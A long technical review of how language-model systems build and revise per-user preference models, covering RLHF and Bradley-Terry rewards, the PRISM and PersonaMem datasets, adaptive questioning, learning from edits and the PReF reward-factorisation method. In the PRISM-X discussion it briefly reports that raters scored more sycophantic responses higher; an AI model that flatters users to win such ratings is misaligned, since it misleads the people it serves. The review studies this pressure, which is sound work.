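# User models for personalising language models over time: design, cost and revision

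## What a user model is and where its costs arise

A user model is the information a system stores about one person to fit a language model's responses to them. Some systems store a few numbers that record how much the person cares about brevity or formality. Others store a paragraph of description or a few weighted guesses about the person. In every case, the purpose is to let two people get different answers to the same question and to make an assistant suit its user better over time.

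*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) defines a personalised language model as one whose response depends on both the query and data about a particular user. These data can include a profile (age, occupation, family), past dialogues, documents and reviews the user wrote, and ratings or choices. A user model is what the system derives from these data and stores for later use.

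### Prompts, training and rewards

A language model takes in a prompt, made up of the user's request and any background the system adds, and writes a response one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. All the text the model can draw on while it writes must fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. The window holds a million tokens in most current Claude models and 200,000 in the others.

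With windows that large, a system could do without a user model and paste in every conversation the user has ever had. That is wasteful, because the whole history then counts as input to every response. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found length to be a smaller problem than inference. It tested OpenAI models up to GPT-5 on the chat histories of simulated users, and cutting a history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing conversations unrelated to the user's preferences made no significant difference. The models still failed to draw the right inference from the evidence that remained. A user model therefore saves tokens and also lets the system do the inference ahead of time and keep the result.

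Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, whereas changing the prompt does not. A developer fine-tunes a model by continuing its training on selected examples, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A variant that takes less computing is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A provider could train one adapter per user, though Liu and colleagues point out that the computing and storage add up when there are many users.

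Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives most chat models their manner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that is higher for better-liked responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

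The preferences mostly take the form of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that a person picks a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose a terse answer scores 1.5 and a long one 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the terse answer should win roughly three times in four. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. To fit a reward model, the developer starts with the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

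### What happens when people disagree

The formula allows for noise but not for people wanting different things, and a standard reward model has no information about who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for such information, which affects the choices but isn't available to the reward model. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response.

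Suppose a hundred people compare three answers to a question about the Thirty Years' War: one terse, one medium-length and one discursive. Forty-five like the terse answer best and the discursive one least, and another forty-five have the opposite order. The last ten like the medium-length answer best and split evenly over which of the other two comes second. The medium-length answer therefore beats each of the others by 55 to 45, while the terse and discursive answers tie. A Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly, with a score of about 0.2 for the medium-length answer and 0 for the others, so the medium-length answer ranks highest even though ninety people preferred another.

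The last step of RLHF can then turn this small lead into a large one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised formula for the trained model, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If β is 10 and three answers start out equally likely, the middling answer goes from a third of all responses to 79%. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Common practice makes the problem worse. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that developers who have several people's verdicts on the same pair normally keep only the majority's, so a 55–45 split enters the training data as if everyone had agreed.

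Training a model on majority preferences can do more harm than making its answers bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes it from the answers. Poorer students lose the advice they most need, while the majority gains only a little convenience. The researchers propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. This shows that users disagree, but not which user wants which answer.

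*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of how much people disagree in practice about which responses they prefer. It contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In its representative American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. The differences persisted when people from different backgrounds asked the same thing, such as whether God exists. PRISM leans towards contested subjects by design, so it probably overstates disagreement over matters such as a spreadsheet formula. But people also differ over everyday style. Lambert attributes the wordiness of RLHF-trained models to the average rater's preference for longer, fuller answers, which are of little use to someone who wants two lines.

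That person could ask for two lines, but people seldom do so reliably. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) add in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* that users may not be aware of all their preferences. PRISM offers some support for this. Participants' survey ratings of how much they cared about various qualities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses, although Kirk and colleagues allow that the task design may partly explain this.

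### Facts, tastes and values

A user model can hold three sorts of thing, and they behave differently enough to be worth keeping apart.

Facts about the user, such as an employer or an allergy, are true or false, and they go out of date. A choice between two responses rarely reveals them, so the user has to mention them, on purpose or in passing. Tastes in style, such as length, tone and format, show up well in choices, and a mistake about them does little more than irritate the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes supplying a model with knowledge about the user from adjusting the style of its responses, and addresses only the second.

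Values, meaning what the user thinks right or important, are the difficult case. They include views on how an assistant should handle abortion or euthanasia. In PRISM's survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of aligning a model with values at all received an average rating of 54, and answers varied widely. Kirk and colleagues also caution that a preference can run against the interests of the user or of other people. This concern applies to a system that learns which political conclusions someone enjoys reading, but not to one that learns to write them shorter emails. If a user model records both simply as "preferences", its operator cannot treat them differently.

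### Three ways to store Ana

Ana, an invented user, is an analyst at an insurance company. At work she asks an assistant for formulas and email drafts and wants terse answers. In the evening she asks it about history and likes long answers with digressions. After eight months she leaves the insurer to teach mathematics at a secondary school. The stored fact about her job is now false. She presumably still likes long answers about history, but it is unclear whether she still wants terse answers at work, since a teacher preparing a lesson may want the reasoning spelled out.

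A personal reward function would store Ana as a short row of numbers. In the version by Shenfeld and colleagues, the numbers are weights on different base functions that all users share. The row has no explicit record of insurance. Each base function scores a response in light of the prompt, so in principle one of them could reward brevity for work questions alone, provided that earlier users showed the same pattern. If the base functions measured only the response, Ana's choices at work and in the evening would pull the weight on brevity in opposite directions and leave it near zero, which is the pooling problem within one person. When Ana changes jobs, the weights stay the same until she makes new choices.

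A summary profile is a single text: "Ana is an analyst at an insurer. She wants short answers to work questions and enjoys long, wide-ranging ones about history." Ana can read it, and so can any language model. It can hold both facts and preferences. Its weakness, according to Liu and colleagues, is that compression loses information. For example, the sentence about short answers doesn't show whether it is based on two remarks or two hundred, which would be useful to know when Ana starts teaching.

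A user model can record uncertainty by storing several weighted hypotheses. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) maintains five sentences about what the user may currently want, each with a weight that rises when the sentence predicts the user's choices well. For Ana, the list might include "wants short answers to work questions" at 0.6, "wants short answers during office hours, whatever the subject" at 0.3, and "wants short answers only when asking for a formula" at 0.1. All three fit an analyst's weekday. Her first few weeks of teaching would begin to show which fits best, and the system would already have the alternatives stored.

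Ana's case also shows why no setting is right for everybody. Hwang and colleagues describe the central problem as building a representation that is both stable and revisable. A user model that changed with every request would lose her taste for digression each morning, while one that hardly changed would still describe her as an insurance analyst.

### Where the costs fall

Published results tend to advertise one saving at a time. It helps to count in six places.

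| Cost | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on the user | Answers, edits, time, personal disclosure | 10 to 20 choices between responses (Shenfeld and colleagues) |
| Burden on the earlier population | The same, from people whose data trained the shared parts | 70 minutes on average from each PRISM participant (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Computation at set-up | Training done before the user arrives | About 500 steps of reinforcement learning for a model that writes user summaries (Jiang and colleagues) |
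| Computation at each update | Working new evidence into the user model | Scoring every candidate response under each of five hypotheses (Shen and colleagues) |
| Computation at each response | Reading the user model and applying it | 2,000 tokens of summary in place of 32,000 of history (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Effort to revise | What it takes to reflect a change or an objection | Editing one sentence, or collecting fresh choices |

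The first two rows are linked. A new user needs to give only ten to twenty answers because other people have already answered, whereas a separate reward model for each user would typically need thousands. The base functions come from an earlier population's comparisons of responses, with each comparison linked to the person who made it. For a sense of scale, PRISM involved 1,500 people at 70 minutes each, or about 1,750 hours. A company with millions of users may already have such data, but a small clinic or school does not. For these organisations, a method that starts from an ordinary language model and needs no population data may take less work overall, even if it requires more from each user.

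A system can also shift computation between rows. If Ana asks 20 questions a day and the system reads 32,000 tokens of history each time, it reads 640,000 tokens a day. With a 2,000-token summary it reads 40,000, plus whatever it needs to keep the summary current. Jiang and colleagues update theirs about once every 5,000 tokens of conversation, so a summary is clearly worthwhile for a frequent user, but it may not be for someone who asks one question a month. Shen and colleagues reduce the number of updates by first checking whether an exchange contains any evidence of preference, and on PRISM they skipped the update for 49% of exchanges.

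Effort to revise is the hardest row to quantify, so it is easy to leave out. The effort depends on who wants the change. Ana can correct a sentence about her employer in seconds, but she can only change a weight of 0.37 on an unnamed base function by waiting until her choices have shifted it.

### PRISM and PersonaMem-v2

Two datasets recur in the experiments on user models, and the limits of each affect how far the results carry.

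PRISM's participants are real people, born in 75 countries. They filled in a survey, described their values and their ideal assistant in their own words, and then held up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a sliding scale, which the software recorded as a hidden number from 1 to 100, and continued with the best-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, which researchers can convert into comparisons. All of it is in English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. PRISM also has two limits that matter for a user like Ana. It can reveal very little about a taste for long answers, because the models were instructed to stay within 50 words, and it cannot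 show anyone's preferences changing over months, because each person took part for only a little over an hour.

PersonaMem-v2 has long user histories, which PRISM lacks, but its users are synthetic. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 personas with more than 20,000 preferences in total, and to write conversations that reveal most of these preferences indirectly. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions what they like to eat. Some preferences change over time, and some users ask the assistant to forget something. Each test question offers four reasonable responses, only one of which suits the user, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The tested models chose correctly 49% of the time when the user's preference matched a stereotype of people like them and 33% when it went against one, so they seem to have relied more on stereotypes than on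 the individual user's history.

GPT-5 also checked the data, and a version of it graded the free-form answers, so a method could score well partly because its assumptions about how people reveal themselves match those built into GPT-5. The successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), replaces the invented personas with 200 anonymised real users and about four million records of what they did online. Shen and colleagues ran their experiments with weighted hypotheses before any wide use of PersonaMem-v3. They sampled 50 users each from PRISM and PersonaMem-v2, all with more than 20 recorded exchanges.

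## Collecting evidence about a user's preferences

A deployed assistant can ask users about their preferences, as PRISM did, or infer them from what users do anyway, as PersonaMem-v2 requires. Both methods give only indirect evidence, because a click, a sentence or a correction may have causes other than the user's preferences.

### Choices, ratings and behaviour

Each pairwise choice takes Ana as long as reading two answers. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people bring personal questions to chatbots, 198 people each compared ten pairs of responses in a task planned for ten minutes, or about a minute a pair. Simpler material takes less time. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, found that people judged short scenes from a computer game in about 16 seconds each. At a minute a pair, the ten to twenty choices in Shenfeld and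 colleagues' method would take Ana ten to twenty minutes. The method keeps the number that low partly by picking informative pairs. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and much less if almost anyone would have chosen the same way.

When a user prefers one answer to another, almost anyone would often make the same choice, because one answer is better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years to compare four Llama models without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, one was trained on everybody's PRISM ratings pooled together, one was trained on the same ratings plus a small set of learned numbers for each participant, and one received a description of the participant in its prompt. When participants picked their favourite first response, the individually trained model won 31.8% of the time,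 the pooled one 28.5%, the unmodified one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. So about two thirds of the individually trained model's gain over the unmodified one came from learning what people in general like.

People in general also prefer longer responses. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of winning. If that held for two otherwise equal responses, one 200 characters longer would win about 71% of the time. Among conversations of equal length, participants also gave 2.25 more points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale. A user model built from Ana's choices could record these general preferences as her personal taste. Offering her pairs of similar length and quality removes part of the problem, and so does comparing her choices with what most people chose.

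Ratings show how much a user prefers one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. With a slider, Ana can mark one answer as slightly better and another as far worse. In PRISM-X, ratings separated the individually trained model from the pooled one by 1.5 points, while final rankings could not distinguish them. But people do not use sliders very consistently. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, even though both judgements covered the same conversations. A user model should therefore not be expected to predict a person's rankings much better than that person's own ratings do.

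Real choices, such as which of two drafts Ana sends, take no extra time and give her a reason to choose carefully, but behaviour can be hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched participants' stated favourites only about 30–39% of the time, when chance would give roughly 25%. A long exchange can mean that Ana is enjoying herself or that the first answer failed. Bids for a weekly subscription matched ratings much better, at 72.3%, but the bids were hypothetical. Sending one draft and discarding the other is better evidence than attention, though Ana may have chosen that draft because its figures were right.

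### Questionnaires and adaptive questioning

One questionnaire answer can give a designer information that would take many observed choices to infer. The answers also seem to last. When PRISM-X participants reread the descriptions of their ideal assistant they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that they still fitted. But people may describe the assistant they think they ought to want, and they answer less carefully as the questionnaire gets longer. It therefore helps to ask only a few well-chosen questions.

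CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses correlations between preferences. For example, someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples as well.

1. Before the new user arrives, the system learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It represents each user by a hidden variable, either a short list of numbers or a type, that accounts for the pattern.
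2. For the new user, it starts with the population's spread of values for that variable.
3. It asks about the preference whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty. One version measures uncertainty about the hidden variable and another about the single preference.
4. It updates its estimate by Bayes' rule and returns to step 3 until it has used up its questions.
5. It predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the answer.

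Suppose Ana asks about the Thirty Years' War, and that earlier users with history questions came in two equally common types. Of the first type, 90% wanted background and 80% wanted anecdotes. Of the second, 10% wanted background and 20% wanted anecdotes. Half of each type wanted a list of dates. Before any questions, each of these preferences has a probability of 50% for Ana. If she says she wants background, the probability that she belongs to the first type becomes

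0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and the probability that she wants anecdotes rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, although nobody asked her about them. Her type is initially uncertain by one bit. The question about background removes 0.53 bits of that on average, the one about anecdotes 0.28 and the one about dates nothing, so the system asks about background first. The example also exposes a weakness. A wish for dates goes with nothing else, so the system can learn of it only by asking, and a rule that looks only for information about types gives it no reason to ask.

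Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with 100 problems in each field and 50 simulated users per problem. Each problem had 15 possible preferences, but a user cared about only two to four, so a badly chosen question usually asked about something that didn't matter to the user. CAPE asked five questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote the final answers and scored how well they suited the user, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written from the user's full true profile. CAPE, which has about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8. An 8-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions averaged 68.5.

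In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work. The first question is whether they like a conversational tone, and one answers with a strong yes and the other with a strong no. CAPE then asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and after five questions it has found all three of each user's real preferences. The model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

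A system that asks nothing and assumes everyone has average preferences scored from 72 to 82 depending on the field, with a mean of 75.5, which is better than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Asking five questions added about five points, but choosing them adaptively contributed little of that gain. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, while five random ones, interpreted with the same knowledge of which preferences go together, closed 21%. The difference is equivalent to saving one question. Without that knowledge, which comes from earlier users' profiles, scores stayed near the population average, so most of the gain depends on those profiles.

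Bose and colleagues treat every task as a fresh start and do not address learning across sessions, so the five questions would recur with each request. At 20 requests a day, Ana would face 100 questions. A usable version would have to store her answers and ask again only when a request raised something new. It would also have to handle people who contradict themselves, since the simulated users never did.

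*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used real answers from American and British respondents to the World Values Survey and let the system decide when to stop asking questions. It stops when the expected benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's. On average it stopped after 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the benefit of knowing all the respondent's answers. Computerised adaptive testing, the standard method for shortening exams, places each person on a single scale and kept at most 42%. The difference was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that the full questionnaire raised accuracy by only about three points. On a second survey, about beliefs and opinions, *VISTA* kept 62.5% of the benefit after asking a quarter of the questions. Both tests used survey answers to predict other survey answers. Xu and colleagues caution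 that values predict behaviour only modestly, so answers to eight good questions about religion and politics may be of little use in predicting how Ana wants a spreadsheet explained.

Some users may tolerate more questions than others. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found signs that reactions to being questioned differed more between users than between tasks. If so, a user model could usefully store each user's tolerance for questions along with their answers.

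### Criticism and reflective dialogue

All these methods assume that Ana has a preference to report, but on unfamiliar matters she may have to work it out first. Blair and colleagues built a system, based on GPT-3.5, that tries to help with this. It shows users a varied handful of examples and asks for a critique of each. It then guesses what they are paying attention to, suggests considerations they have not mentioned, and asks whether these matter. Users who change their minds can go back over the examples. Finally, the system asks about the example it is least sure how to judge. The whole conversation then goes into the prompt of a language model, which uses it as a personal reward function, written in words, to judge new cases on the user's behalf.

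In one study by Blair and colleagues, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a game where characters pick apples in each other's orchards. In another, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act when someone will be hurt whatever it does. The dialogues averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the apple game and from 53% to 65% with the cars, compared with a version that collected critiques but skipped the reflection. The second estimate is very rough because it comes from only nine people (the 95% interval for the gain is 4 to 27 points).

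Participants also labelled 50 scenes each, which allows dialogue to be compared with plain labelling for similar effort. In the apple game, thirty labels took about eight minutes, and a small neural network trained on them reached 59%, well below the dialogue. With the cars, thirty labels took about seven minutes, and a similar network reached 79%, well above the dialogue. Dialogue did better where people's standards were idiosyncratic, whereas labelling did better where the relevant features were few and already given as numbers. Pooling everyone's labels did no better than guessing in the apple game, where people disagreed about respect, but reached 77% with the cars, where they largely agreed.

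Participants gave their labels after the dialogue, which complicates the comparison. They had already thought the matter through, and that may have made their labels more consistent. Several also said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The dialogue may have helped them reflect, as intended, or the language model may have introduced criteria that it could then predict well. In either case, 16 minutes of dialogue is hard to justify for learning Ana's taste in emails. It makes more sense for something like how an assistant should mark her pupils' work, where she would want to settle her own standards anyway.

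### Edits and writing samples

Ana already corrects drafts before sending them, so collecting her edits takes her no extra time, and an edit shows what she wanted, not just that she was dissatisfied. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) established an approach to learning from such edits. After each substantial edit, the paper's system, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains the change, and stores the description with a representation of the text Ana was working on. For the next draft, it retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar texts and combines them into an instruction. The paper measures success by how few tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace.

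Over 200 rounds with a user played by GPT-4, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with no learning. The simulated user wanted different formats for different texts, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. Two simpler systems looked for one preference that would cover everything, and on summaries they caused more editing than a system that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that acting confidently on a wrong preference does more harm than having none. If Ana cuts an email to three lines because her manager reads on a phone, a system that stores "likes short text" will also shorten the history she reads in the evening, where she wants detail.

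*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can also stop short of what the user wanted, and distinguishes three ways of learning from the same edit. A developer can treat the edited text as a model answer, treat it as the winner of a pairwise comparison with the original draft, or try to minimise the amount of editing. If Ana fixes the worst sentence and sends the rest unchanged, her version is a poor model answer but still better than the draft. Misra and colleagues train separate models on these readings, then use the current user's edits to choose which model to rely on. In Gao and colleagues' two tasks, again with simulated users, this did better than any single reading. None of the three readings distinguishes a corrected fact from a corrected style, and if Ana dislikes a draft so much that she throws it away, there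 is no edit to learn from.

A writing sample takes even less effort, since Ana can paste in an old email. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a writing sample and two candidate texts, reasons in words about their style and scores each candidate. The samples in the training data were texts by real authors. The better candidate in each pair was another text by the same author or a lightly reworded one. The worse candidate came from a different author or from a language model, sometimes one imitating the author. The researchers first trained the reward model to reproduce a larger model's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for ranking each pair correctly.

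From a single sample, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the right text 94–95% of the time in familiar genres and 92% of the time in genres absent from its training data, such as blogs and chat logs. The same model without the special training scored 72–78%. Using three samples instead of one raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did equally well with no special training, so Li and colleagues mainly showed that a smaller model can do the task. The standard tests covered only five authors.

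The larger problem is that the test treats text as correct when it resembles the author's own writing, though nobody asked the authors what they would like to read. Ana's writing style and her reading preferences nearly coincide when a model drafts emails in her name, but they may differ when it answers her questions, because her work emails are terse and she likes long answers about history. Turning writing samples into a description also loses information. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) found that generated texts followed the user's preferences more closely when the prompt included past examples as well as the inferred description, but this made the preference text about fourteen times as long.

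### What conversation logs cost

Ordinary conversation logs seem to be an easy source of evidence. A user such as Ana does nothing extra, and her conversations continue to provide new evidence, including facts like her new job. Many turns contain no evidence of her preferences, but a system can skip those.

Collecting this evidence costs the user some privacy. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about people who donated their data. The researchers could find a request to remember something in only 4% of cases. They estimate that 28% of entries held personal data as European law defines it and that 52% held something psychological, such as a fear of failure. More than half of the participants had at least one entry in a specially protected category such as health. The percentages are approximate because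 GPT-4o classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on the legal categories. Still, the results leave little doubt that a log kept for personalisation collects far more than simple preferences such as email length.

It is less clear how much this bothers people. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular users what a language model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. Participants judged 77% of 215 inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, even though the researchers had picked about half of the inferences for being sensitive. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some inferences were true but unwelcome, while others were wrong because the system had taken a pasted job description as fact about the user or a single request as a habit, which are typical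 errors when working from logs. Comfort also depended on who would use the information, falling from 3.75 for the chatbot's provider to 2.58 for advertisers. A log that seems harmless when Ana writes it can therefore bother her later if it is put to a different use.

Passive logs therefore still burden users, though unevenly, and many users will hardly notice. Some of the time they save is also needed later to check the inferences. If Ana had 100 inferences on file and spent 15 seconds checking each, she would need 25 minutes, which is longer than the average reflective dialogue, and deleting the bad ones would take more time. PRISM-X participants rated methods that ask for explicit input at 74 out of 100 for acceptability and methods that infer things passively at 52. A sensible compromise is to use the log to suggest a change and ask Ana to confirm it. Confirming whether she has left the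 insurer takes her a few seconds and prevents months of wrong guesses.

The table shows how much time each signal takes and which kinds of user model can use it. The times for questionnaires and writing samples are rough estimates.

| Signal | User's time | Which designs can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | About 1 minute per pair of chatbot answers | Reward function directly; hypotheses, by changing their weights; summary, once a language model has described the pattern |
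| Ratings | Similar reading time per answer | The same, after conversion into comparisons |
| Choices among real options | None extra | Reward function and hypotheses, as weak evidence |
| Questionnaire | 1 to 3 minutes for five to eight questions | All three; a reward function needs earlier users' data to interpret the answers |
| Criticism in dialogue | 16 to 18 minutes | Summary and hypotheses; reward function if a language model does the scoring |
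| Edits to drafts | None beyond the editing itself | Reward function, as edited text over original; summary and hypotheses, as inferred descriptions |
| Writing samples | About 1 minute to find and paste one | Reward function for style; summary of style |
| Conversation logs | None at first; perhaps 25 minutes to check 100 inferences | Summary and hypotheses; reward function only where the logs contain choices or edits |

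## Learning a separate reward function for each user

Pairwise choices are well suited to learning a reward function, and the simplest way to build one for Ana is to train a reward model on her choices alone, so that other people's preferences don't influence it. However, this takes many choices. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained such models for simulated users, each model needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. At a minute per comparison, Ana would spend more than eight hours comparing answers.

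The method needs so much data because a reward model has far more adjustable numbers than one person's choices can determine. Typically, a language model converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent the text, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Twenty choices carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million kinds of user. Countless settings of a thousand weights will fit all twenty choices but predict different answers for the twenty-first. Adjusting the language model as well makes the problem worse. With 5 to 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results by leaving it frozen.

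Much of what a model learns from 500 comparisons is not specific to Ana. It has to learn which texts count as brief and which as formal, and it can learn that from other people's choices.

### Shared features and personal weights

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, splits the job accordingly. The reward that user i gets from response y to prompt x is

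r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of features, the scores that the shared base functions give the response, and λ_i is an equally short list of weights belonging to the user. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If d is the difference between the features of two responses a and b, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ_i · d))

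The data for learning the features can be arranged in a table with a row for each earlier user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for the user's choice. Attributes, one of the paper's datasets, has 100 pairs and 84 users played by GPT-4o, so its table has 8,400 cells. If every user has eight weights and every pair has eight feature differences, 1,472 numbers must account for all 8,400 choices. This works only if people's tastes overlap a good deal, which is PReF's central assumption. The training has three steps.

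1. Treat the 1s and 0s as rough probabilities and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that finds the short lists of numbers for rows and columns whose products come closest to reproducing the table.
2. Train a neural network to predict the column numbers from the text, so that responses nobody has rated also get features.
3. Adjust the network and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights (regularisation).

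Training starts from an SVD because the model multiplies weights by features. An error in one can offset an error in the other, so training from a random start can end at many different solutions. Over ten runs with different random seeds, results varied much more without the SVD start, especially for new users. Doubling every feature and halving every weight also leaves all the predictions unchanged, and the penalty keeps the values from becoming extreme.

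Mixing the features, like rescaling them, can leave the predictions unchanged, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person would name. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 read the responses at either end of each main direction of variation and suggest a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits the researchers had given the simulated users.

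### Ana's first answers

For a new user the features stay fixed, and the system only has to fit the weights. This is logistic regression, a routine calculation with a single best answer. Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality, and Ana chooses between two drafts of an email. The draft she picks scores 1 point higher on brevity and half a point lower on formality, so d = (1, −0.5). Before she answers, her weights are zero and the predicted chance of this choice is 0.50. The system then looks for the weights that maximise

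log σ(λ · d) − ½‖λ‖²

where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is larger when the weights predict Ana's choice confidently, while the second holds them back. At the maximum the two balance, which gives

λ = (1 − σ(λ · d)) d

The weights λ are therefore a multiple c of d. Since d · d = 1.25, c satisfies c = 1 − σ(1.25c), which gives c ≈ 0.38 and λ ≈ (0.38, −0.19). The predicted chance that Ana would make the same choice again rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Ten choices like the first would raise it to 0.86.

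The formula must subtract the penalty, although Equation 6 in the PReF paper adds it. If the penalty were added, the system could always improve the total by making the weights larger, so no best fit would exist. The paper's formula for uncertainty is also consistent with subtraction.

One answer leaves it unclear whether Ana liked the draft for being short or for being informal. PReF picks the next pair to reduce that kind of doubt. With the penalty above, it summarises the evidence so far in the matrix

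H = I + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, p is the predicted chance of each choice, and the sum runs over the pairs Ana has judged. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to the square root of dᵀH⁻¹d. That comes to 0.98 for a repeat of the first pair and 1.12 for a pair with d = (0.5, 1), in which one draft is somewhat shorter and much more formal. The system therefore asks about the second kind of pair. If Ana takes the shorter, more formal draft, her weights become (0.57, 0.19), so brevity was what mattered. If she takes the other, they become (0.19, −0.57), and informality mattered more.

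Finding or writing two responses that differ in just this way is harder than showing any two available responses, but it seems worth the effort. In a test with simulated users, 15 chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones, which would save Ana about 25 minutes. The number of questions needed also depends on the number of features, since each feature adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six features.

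### How well PReF works

The best evidence for PReF comes from a study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights, using features learned from the simulated Attributes users. The last 15 tested those weights by pairing an ordinary GPT-4o answer with a personalised rewrite of it, and the volunteers did not know that the purpose had changed. The personalised answer had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Of the 25 participants whose results are shown individually, some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes may not have included anything the indifferent participants cared about.

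PReF chose each rewrite from a large pool to best suit the volunteer's weights. The study did not compare these rewrites with ones chosen from the same pool for an average user, so it is harder to tell how much of the 67% win rate came from personalisation. Some of the wins may reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares, as much of the gain in PRISM-X did.

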